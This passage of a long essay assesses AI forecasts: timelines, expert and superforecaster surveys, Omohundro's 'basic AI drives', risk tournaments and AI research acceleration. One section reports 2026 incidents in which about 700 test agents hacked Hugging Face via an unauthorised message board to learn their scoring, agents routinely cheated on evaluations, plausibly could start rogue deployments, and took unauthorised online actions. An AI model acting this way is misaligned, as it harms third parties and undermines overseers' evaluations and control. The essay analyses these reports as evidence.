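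By August the group's estimate had risen. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts the pace at 70% to 90%, a delay factor of 1.1 to 1.4. The group had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable. They found their largest error was on public concern, as it had been for the AI Digest respondents. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026 and found no sign that it had. But they were about right that China's best models would be six months behind.

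The forecasts tended to be too high, but revenue is the main exception. The forecast for the leading company at the end of 2025 was $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The forecast for September 2026 was $38 billion, far below Anthropic's actual rate.

The grade affects when the authors expect AI to be able to replace a leading company's software engineers. They calculate mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and early 2028 at 60%. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of recent years. He adds that it showed the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. One author's median for an AI that could outdo the best programmers was 2030.

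### When experts expect AGI

In the same spring 2026 survey, the institute asked the LEAP panel about AGI, which it defined strictly. An AI system on sale to the public would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, so the experts' figures suggest only about a 40% chance by 2050.

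Superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have. The panel twice rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. On one question, the superforecasters came to expect faster progress than the experts did. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast.

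AI researchers in general have moved their dates too, from a median of 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The review leaves open whether they were responding to real progress or repeating the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The habit alone is a poor explanation, because people who always say "in about 20 years" would have named a later date in the second survey.

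The results of surveys like these depend heavily on how the questions are worded. An early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best description. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, which left sceptics with no suitable answer.

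The answers were also easy to mistake for probabilities. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25% for "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics raised this problem, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI has also improved at forecasting. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* described a disagreement over when AI would match the best human forecasters. The forecaster Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two.

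Nine months later the Forecasting Research Institute announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, the institute's own test, consists of questions about real events. It compares AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which is a high standard because a group's median forecast is usually much better than its typical member's. Some of the AI systems have a similar advantage because they combine several models' forecasts.

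A separate contest on Metaculus gave almost the same result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been about 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every program.

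Cowen's forecast has therefore held if a statistical tie counts as a match, and Silver's timeline was more than ten times too long. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, made a similar but smaller mistake. In 2025 he wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and suspected they might be the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing new insights. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he abandoned the argument about new insights once the models began solving open problems in mathematics.

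## Predictions of danger from AI

People can agree about how capable AI will become and still disagree about whether it will be dangerous. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger. The median forecast in each group was a chance of about 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But by the end of the project, the worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

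So someone can be right about AI's abilities and wrong about its dangers. In the tournament in section 9, forecasters' short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with their beliefs about catastrophe. Claims about danger should therefore be judged separately from claims about ability.

Some people predict misbehaviour, meaning that AI will do harmful things nobody asked it to do. Some predict misuse, such as propaganda or cyberattacks, and some predict catastrophe. Events have begun to test the predictions of misbehaviour and misuse. A prediction of catastrophe by 2100 can't be judged until the catastrophe happens or the century ends.

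### Omohundro's drives

The best-known argument that AI systems would misbehave comes from the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. For example, a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, if it predicts that there would then be fewer paperclips. It also has a reason to gather resources, which it can turn into paperclips, and to stop anyone changing its goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

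Armstrong and colleagues split this into a weak claim, that an AI could end up with such drives, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. They thought Omohundro had made a good case for the weak claim. In his example, a computer's only goal is to play chess well. Improving itself, protecting itself and acquiring more computing power all help it play better chess, so each step is consistent with its programming.

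The strong claim needs more assumptions. Omohundro expected an advanced AI to turn itself into an expected utility maximiser, which gives every outcome a number and chooses the action with the highest average, weighted by probability. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that others can exploit any agent whose choices don't fit this pattern. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny each time to swap their drink for one they prefer. After three swaps, they will have the original drink and three pennies less.

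However, an AI might have good reasons not to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser sacrifices anything it has not assigned a value to, so an AI with a poor understanding of its own goals could permanently lose something it valued. Exact maximising also requires more computation than any real computer can do. People are not maximisers, yet they rarely let anyone exploit them in the same way repeatedly.

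Human behaviour also poses a problem for the strong claim, because many people turn down powerful careers and few work hard at becoming more rational. Its supporters have to explain why AI would differ from these people, or why these people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues found no real evidence for either in Omohundro's paper. They still thought his argument was useful as a simplified model, much as economists use supply and demand curves without believing that every shopper follows them.

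They also counted it in his favour that critics kept proposing easy ways to remove the danger and supporters of the argument found a flaw in each one. This is some evidence that the problem is hard to fix, but it doesn't show that most AI systems would have the drives.

Other critics rejected the whole idea. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on a Dutch university blog, disputed the claim that the end always justifies the means for a goal-seeking machine. The argument then still rested mostly on theory.

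### What AI agents did in 2026

Much better evidence came in the summer of 2026 from AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks on their own by using software. While OpenAI was testing agents' cybersecurity skills, some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, which lasted several days. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

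The attack supports the weak claim well. The agents had the harmless goal of doing well on a test, but in pursuing it they broke into another company's computers without being asked to. They sought access and information, which are resources of a kind. The attack is not good evidence about self-protection, because the agents were not mainly trying to avoid being switched off.

It is weaker evidence for the strong claim because, although more than half of the agents took part, they all came from one company and could read one another's messages. That makes them closer to a single case than to 1,200 separate ones. Evidence from several companies is more useful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal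 "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without people's knowledge. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on those two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. METR's president also discussed industry-wide patterns with a US Senate subcommittee in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

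Agents from more than one company clearly have this problem. But they are all language models trained in broadly similar ways, so their behaviour can't establish what AI "of any design" would do. METR also concluded only that agents could plausibly have started rogue deployments, not that they did.

Omohundro may not have identified the right cause either. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". It attributes the cheating to training, in which companies reward models for solving problems by any available means, or, more precisely, for convincing people that they have solved them. On this account, models cheat because training rewarded cheating, whereas Omohundro expected a system to work out for itself that breaking a rule or gaining resources would help it reach its goal.

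The incidents of 2026 fit both accounts, but the two lead to different forecasts. If bad habits from training cause the cheating, companies should be able to reduce it by grading models more carefully. If planning causes it, the problem should get worse as models get better at planning, unless someone finds a way to counteract it.

The weak claim held, at least for seeking resources. The strong claim is not checkable as Omohundro worded it, because if an AI behaves well, a supporter can say that its developers counteracted the drives or that it is not yet advanced enough.

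Commentators disagreed about how to describe the incidents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major cases of agents escaping the closed environments meant to contain them, but says that calling them "rogue" unhelpfully treats software as human. That is a reasonable complaint about headlines, but it doesn't count against Omohundro's prediction, which was about what AI systems would do, not whether they resemble people.

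In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the attack "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible. He is right about the general kind of behaviour. But Omohundro gave no date or list of expected incidents, and matching a broad warning to an event afterwards is easier than predicting the event.

### Warnings and reassurances that missed

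Warnings about misuse can be right about what AI can do and wrong about the result. *What 2026 Looks Like* is a 2021 scenario by a co-author of *AI 2027*. In a comment on Second Thoughts, he confirms that he was referring to it when he said that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared. There is no agreed measure of effectiveness, so the strict verdict is "not checkable", but he deserves credit for conceding the point. Language models can write propaganda cheaply, but to change an election or a public debate, it also has to reach people and persuade them, much as good image software had to fit into a hospital before it could replace a radiologist.

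Forecasts of AI's potential for misuse have instead been too low. For example, in 2025 OpenAI raised its danger rating for help with weapons of mass destruction, which the typical AI Digest respondent had not expected (section 9). A higher rating means the company thinks its model could help an attacker more, not that an attack has taken place.

Some reassurances have also failed. During the 2023 project, one of the sceptics expected more papers to show AI models pursuing the kinds of subgoal that Omohundro described, but he thought this would simply mean that nobody would trust AI to act as an agent. Three years later, all four companies in METR's report were using agents internally, and OpenAI had run more than a thousand at once in a single test. His forecast gets the verdict "failed" because companies found agents useful enough to deploy despite evidence of bad behaviour.

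Another common reassurance is that people will notice dangers before they become critical and have time to deal with them. The Hugging Face attack fits the claim about noticing, since METR published its investigation about six weeks after the period it covered. It is still unclear whether people will deal with such problems in time.

### Twenty-two forecasters

The institute ran the 2023 project to find out why the two sides disagreed. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

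Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read, argued online and held video calls, and each side learned to summarise the other's best arguments well. Their forecasts still hardly converged. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public took AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

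The groups agreed more about the distant future. The worried group gave a median probability of 40% to a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including huge falls in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

Both groups took an outside view but chose different comparisons. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be very hard. The worried group compared AI with the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Neither comparison is close enough to show which group is right.

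The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. For each, they estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability they would then give to a catastrophe by 2100. The table gives the median estimates for the probability of a "yes".

| Question for 2030 | Worried group | Sceptics | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI supply the key ideas for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems? | 10% | 20% | Yes |
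| Will AI forecast better than the median of ten superforecasters? | 33% | 19% | Roughly level |
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the real world? | 25% | 1% | Open |
| Will developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it hacks, seizes resources or resists control? | 30% | 5% | Open, though agents have hacked |
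| Will AI cause over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days? | 17% | 3% | Open |
| Will AI, acting on its own, heavily influence a democratic election? | 2% | 0.3% | Open |

The mathematics question has the clearest outcome so far. The institute left the ruling to a panel, but the Riemann proof (section 7) seems to meet the standard easily. The sceptics' median forecast scores 0.64 and the worried group's 0.81 (lower is better), so the people who thought AI less dangerous predicted its progress slightly better on this question.

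The answer should hardly affect anyone's view of the danger. The median sceptic had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% if the answer was "yes" and 0.10% if it was "no". The worried group's figures were 20% and about 24%. Neither side treated a mathematical breakthrough as a sign of approaching disaster, so citing the Riemann proof as support for the worried group would be a mistake.

The question about METR was the best the institute found for bringing the two sides closer. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%, because the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. A "no" would reassure the worried group, since years would have passed without the abilities they feared. Even so, the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

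METR's finding about rogue deployments is not quite enough for a "yes". It concerns a minimal deployment inside a company, and "plausibly" is weaker than a conclusion that agents could replicate and avoid deactivation in the real world. In October 2026 the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate* reported a further warning, but "may soon" also falls short of what the question requires. The sceptics' 1% now looks too low, though the question remains open for four more years.

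Few other questions mattered to both groups. Each group said it would learn most from seeing people like its own members change their minds. This meant superforecasters for the sceptics and, for the worried group, researchers in alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the worried group's median estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change.

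Even a disaster might not bring the two sides closer to agreement. Participants considered a scenario in which AI caused two disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first. The median sceptic would still put the chance of an existential catastrophe at only 1.3%. The worried group's median was 37% when people answered in ten minutes, but 17% when they took about an hour, which was lower than their estimate if no such disasters occurred. They may have reasoned that the disasters would force governments to act, but with so few participants, the difference could also be due to chance.

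### What the absence of catastrophe shows

AI had not caused an existential catastrophe by December 2026. To estimate how much this should count against the worried group, suppose someone starts out thinking that the group's forecast of 20% and the sceptics' forecast of 0.12% are equally likely to be right. Suppose also that the risk is spread evenly over the roughly 77 years from the end of the project to 2100. About 3.5 of those years, or 4.5%, have passed.

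On the worried group's forecast, the chance of a catastrophe by now was 4.5% of 20%, or 0.9%. On the sceptics' forecast, it was 4.5% of 0.12%, or about 0.005%. The chance of no catastrophe was therefore 99.1% on one forecast and 99.995% on the other. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these two numbers:

1 × (0.99995 ÷ 0.991) ≈ 1.009

Odds of 1.009 to 1 mean a 50.2% probability that the sceptics' forecast is right, up from 50%. A worried participant who accepts the same assumption about timing should lower their estimate from 20% to 19.3%.

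The assumption about timing makes little difference. If a quarter of the risk up to 2100 had fallen in these first 3.5 years, the probability that the sceptics' forecast is right would have risen to only 51.3%. Reaching 2100 safely would raise it to 55.5%, because even the worried group gives an 80% chance of no catastrophe. A catastrophe would be very strong evidence for the worried group's forecast, since that group considers one 167 times as likely as the sceptics do.

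The METR question can distinguish between the groups much sooner. The worried group gave a "yes" 25% and the sceptics gave it 1%, so someone who began by trusting both equally should place 96% of their trust in the worried group's forecast after a "yes". After a "no", the sceptics' share of that trust would rise from 50% to 57%, slightly more than after 77 years without a catastrophe. But the question tests who better predicts dangerous abilities, and the worried group's own forecast of catastrophe would change little with the answer, to about 25% after a "yes" and 23% after a "no".

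## Which ways of reasoning forecast better, and how that bears on arguments made in 2026

Most arguments about AI's future concern events still years away, but past claims give some evidence about which kinds of argument to trust. The tables at the end of sections 4 to 8 and Brooks's ten forecasts in section 8 contain 57 claims, counting Simon's prediction about a theorem once. Of these, 55 have verdicts. The other two, Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts for the Olympiad, have none because they gave probabilities instead of a yes or no.

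| Style of reasoning | Held | Came true late | Failed | Still open | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility argument | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Argument from present failure | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Trend extrapolation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Extension of early successes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside view (all by Brooks) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Expert intuition | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
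| No stated reason (business leaders and a critic) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

"Expert intuition" here covers researchers and players who judged how hard a task was without giving an explicit argument. The sample is small and hand-picked, so the counts illustrate the styles of reasoning but don't prove that one is better than another. One entry covers 18 promises by car executives. The scoring rule also works against sceptics who say "never" (section 1).

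### How each style did

Six of the seven impossibility arguments failed. The exception is Bar-Hillel's 1960 forecast that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not arrive in the foreseeable future. In the same paper he claimed that no imaginable program could work out which meaning of "pen" was intended, which is one of the worst mistakes in the collection. He gave the same reason for both claims, that the programs of 1960 knew nothing about the world. That was enough to predict failure while researchers kept writing similar programs, but to rule out every program he would have needed to know about methods nobody had invented. An impossibility argument is most useful as an account of what methods lack at the time of writing.

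Arguments based on programs' current failures have a similar weakness. Pierce's committee was right about translation in its 1966 report because it predicted only the immediate future, and the programs were improving slowly. Hut's guess that Go might take a hundred years was about five times too long, because weak programs can improve quickly. Three of the eight claims can't be checked because the forecaster described a fault carefully but never gave a date or test by which a better program could prove the forecast wrong.

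Trend extrapolation has a mixed record. Its clearest success is Alexander's three-year bet on image programs, and its worst failure is Hinton's forecast about radiologists. Image software was improving quickly, but Hinton extended that trend to a job that involves much more than reading images. The method works best when the data measure exactly what the forecaster wants to predict. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that continued current trends (section 9).

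Simon and Gelernter had only a few early successes to go on, with no series of past data to extend. The theorem Simon predicted took at least 3.9 times as long as he expected, and the one Gelernter predicted may have taken 22 times as long as he expected.

Brooks used the outside view when he asked how long earlier technologies had taken to spread. His doubts about robots in homes have held so far, but a driverless taxi service reached San Francisco eight years before the earliest date he allowed. The outside view is a poor guide to exceptional cases because it relies on average ones. Brooks also admits he did not foresee the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his forecasts and 582 times eight years later. He calls that growth, 38% a year, very high for any complex technology.

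One failed wave of forecasts about human-level AI is too little evidence for the cruder outside view that AI always disappoints and that current forecasts must therefore be too hopeful. Muehlhauser examined this argument in 2016 and found that hype about human-level AI had recurred less than the argument implies. The hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. According to Moravec, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that it would take "five to 500 years" and would need new ideas first. The second boom was mostly about expert systems (section 2), and some of those paid off. One that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

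Experts who relied on intuition often got the direction right but the date wrong. Levy, who knew both his own strength and the state of chess programs, won his bet. But Papert hoped a program would be naming tools and cups by the end of one summer, and Kasparov said no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, ten months before one did. People who know a task well, like the chess experts in section 4, can usually see how far a program is from doing it, but not how fast it will improve.

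It also helps to know where one's expertise ends. Brooks recalls that in 2018, when Bitcoin cost over $12,000, he nearly predicted that it would fall to $200. He left the forecast out because the market made no sense to him and he had no experience of pricing cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin never fell that low in the years that followed.

### One big idea or detailed knowledge

Kurzweil's forecasts differ from most trend extrapolation because he applied one idea, accelerating progress, to almost everything. His best result was on supercomputer speed, where the idea fitted well and the speed he forecast arrived about three years late. Luu describes a much worse forecast from 2001, when Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. At that point, people's expected remaining lives would stop getting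 shorter as they aged. The actual rise in 2001 was about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

By 2016 he expected the same milestone by 2029. His predicted date had slipped 18 years in 15 years, so he now thought the milestone was further away than he had at the start. Luu finds that he kept using the same method after most of his checkable forecasts had failed.

Forecasts about computer chips show how a trend can mislead someone who doesn't know its cause. Kurzweil drew a curve through past figures for chips, including one from before silicon, and concluded that even the rate of exponential growth was rising. Luu, who followed the industry at the time, recalls that engineers expected the recent burst of progress to be temporary. They also knew that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Lecturers were already teaching this to undergraduates.

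Luu's wider review supports the same distinction. Luu began with people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. Most relied on a few big ideas, such as exponential growth or the power of quantum physics, and knew little about the subjects they applied them to. Michio Kaku scored 3%, Kurzweil 7% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Alvin Toffler's predictions were mostly too vague to score, but he tended to declare a trend important just before it stopped.

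For comparison, Luu included people with better records. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50%, and the early leaders of Microsoft gave no clear dates but were very accurate about which technologies would matter. These forecasters knew their subjects in detail, had access to a lot of information inside large technology companies, and tended to learn from their mistakes.

Luu acknowledges choosing the successful forecasters from memory, not from an independent list, so people with equally deep knowledge but poor records may be missing from the comparison. It also compares futurists who wrote about many subjects with engineers who wrote about their own industry, which is easier to predict.

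Luu compared these results with *Superforecasting*, a book based on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, and found that the two broadly agreed about what worked. This gives the results some outside support, since Luu avoided reading other assessments of forecasting methods until almost all of the review was written. Tetlock mainly studied people forecasting outside their own fields, so his best forecasters could not rely on years of experience. They studied the data closely and learned its limits. In both accounts, people who examine the details of each case forecast better than people who apply one favourite idea to every case.

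Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall in the 2022 tournament, and both badly underestimated progress in mathematics, so detailed knowledge of a field is not enough to forecast it well. Such knowledge seems to help most when forecasters also check old forecasts and change the method that produced the errors.

### Did each style simply suit its period?

Another explanation is that sceptics looked wise while AI progressed slowly, and extrapolators looked wise once deep learning took off in 2012. One way to test this is to grade the claims made before 2012 at two dates.

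| Claims made before 2012 | Held | Came true late | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, graded at the end of 2011 | 3 | Does not arise | 4 | 5 |
| Sceptics, graded now | 3 | Does not arise | 9 | 0 |
| Enthusiasts, graded at the end of 2011 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Enthusiasts, graded now | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

By the end of 2011, none of these enthusiasts had been right on time. The sceptics' four failures were all about chess, and their other claims had either held or were still open. Fifteen years later, all the open claims have failed. The sceptics' reasoning didn't get worse in the meantime, so how well a way of reasoning scores depends heavily on the period graded.

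But it doesn't explain everything. Chess ratings rose steadily from the 1970s, and extending that trend would have given a useful forecast decades before deep learning (section 4). After 2012, some sceptics still forecast well. Brooks, for example, was right to doubt that robots would soon carry parcels into houses. Hinton understood deep learning better than almost anyone, but his forecast about hospitals was wrong.

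A better explanation is that sceptics tend to be right about a field until researchers find a method that keeps improving as they add computing power or data, after which extrapolating from past progress works better. Chess had such a method by the 1970s, image recognition by 2012 and language a few years later. Researchers may not have found one for household robots yet.

This explanation is easier to apply in hindsight. A Go player in 2005 could not have known that neural networks would master the game. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive in the 1960s, and that would have been reasonable, because Dreyfus was right about what the programs lacked. Still, forecasters can look for a measure that is already rising, find out what is driving it, and state how long they expect a current weakness to last. These steps are useful for four disputes that were still open in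 late 2026.

### Can language models do professional research?

Language models can now do original research to a professional standard in mathematics, contrary to what some sceptics argue. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, and AI has solved many other open problems (section 7). The dispute is now about research whose results a computer can't check.

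Epoch AI has some of the best evidence for the sceptics. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In the results, published in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

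One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows how a model can fail at research despite being good at programming. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, whereas a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's more creative tests, said he was not surprised that models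 fall short on open-ended tasks.

A plausible cause is that companies improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards good answers. This is straightforward when a computer can run a program or check a proof, but much harder when the model has to judge whether a new research direction is worth a year's work.

Enthusiasts can point to the speed of change. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. It also reports that Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, had the model do original academic research and called the model "jagged AGI", meaning brilliant at some things and weak at others. These are selected successes. Epoch chose its tasks before it saw the results, so its evidence is better for judging ordinary work.

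However, the sceptics are arguing from present failure, and their figures go out of date quickly. In November a reader replied to Epoch's article with a still lower figure, writing that the best agent had completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI on real freelance work, to a professional standard. That was the score when the test first came out. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5, an older model than the ones Epoch tested, reached 15.8%.

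Epoch's own results may be changing just as fast. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard for employees, but Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 82%, compared with 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the two rounds of results are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% in under a month. The remaining 18 points could take much longer, because Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier criteria first.

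Forecasts by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, show how to make the claim checkable. In February he tried to get AI to do three of his own tasks, and his standard was whether the result was good enough for him to use. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives his forecasts as probabilities.

| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model | 10% | Late 2027 |
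| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | 10% | Mid-2028 |

For the website, Ho extrapolated the trend in METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. He found no clear trend for writing articles, so he relied on intuition and gave a later date, although he finds writing articles easier than building the website. He also expects to still have his job after AI can do all three tasks, because he will move on to whatever AI still does badly.

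A fair test of the wider claim would give models and professionals the same new research questions and have experts judge the work without knowing who did it. If models regularly did as well as the professionals in several fields that lack automatic checks, the sceptics would be wrong. On current evidence the sceptics are right about most open-ended research, but that conclusion needs regular retesting. Epoch has already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt.

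### Will AI speed up AI research?

If AI can do AI research, it may help build better systems, which could then do more of the research. People call this loop recursive self-improvement. Kurzweil also expected each improvement to speed up the next, but the growth he predicted often failed to appear. The argument is stronger in 2026 because researchers have begun to measure the loop inside companies.

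METR studied one of them in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found AI's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research, and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

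Some informed people had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In the spring, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. By November he projected from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and he thought nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

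Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

A second piece of evidence comes from figures OpenAI released for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the company trains it to be a useful assistant. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

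Two pseudonymous writers on the forum LessWrong offer other explanations. The first, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to build larger base models while its researchers kept finding improvements, and that all this ordinary human work paid off at once when OpenAI solved the problem. This fits a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that its model of about March 2026 brought together two years of research. The writer doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have considered it.

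The other explanation concerns test scores. Commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast that year, when they learned to reason at length before answering. Agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company's rate has therefore doubled once, and Anthropic's may have doubled later because it made the same change in training later.

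This objection is serious because METR's estimate depends on both whether progress doubled and why. A single jump can look like the start of a steeper trend. But such a jump doesn't rule out help from AI, since a company could use agents to develop the new training methods faster.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of what people care about. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. The main indexes of AI capability show no break comparable to the recent fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs. A sevenfold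 change in loss therefore doesn't imply a sevenfold change in useful progress.

A July test gives a more modest picture. METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They started from the record of 85.56 seconds. Interviews with two leading contestants suggested that a person needs about 16 hours to make the training 1% faster. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

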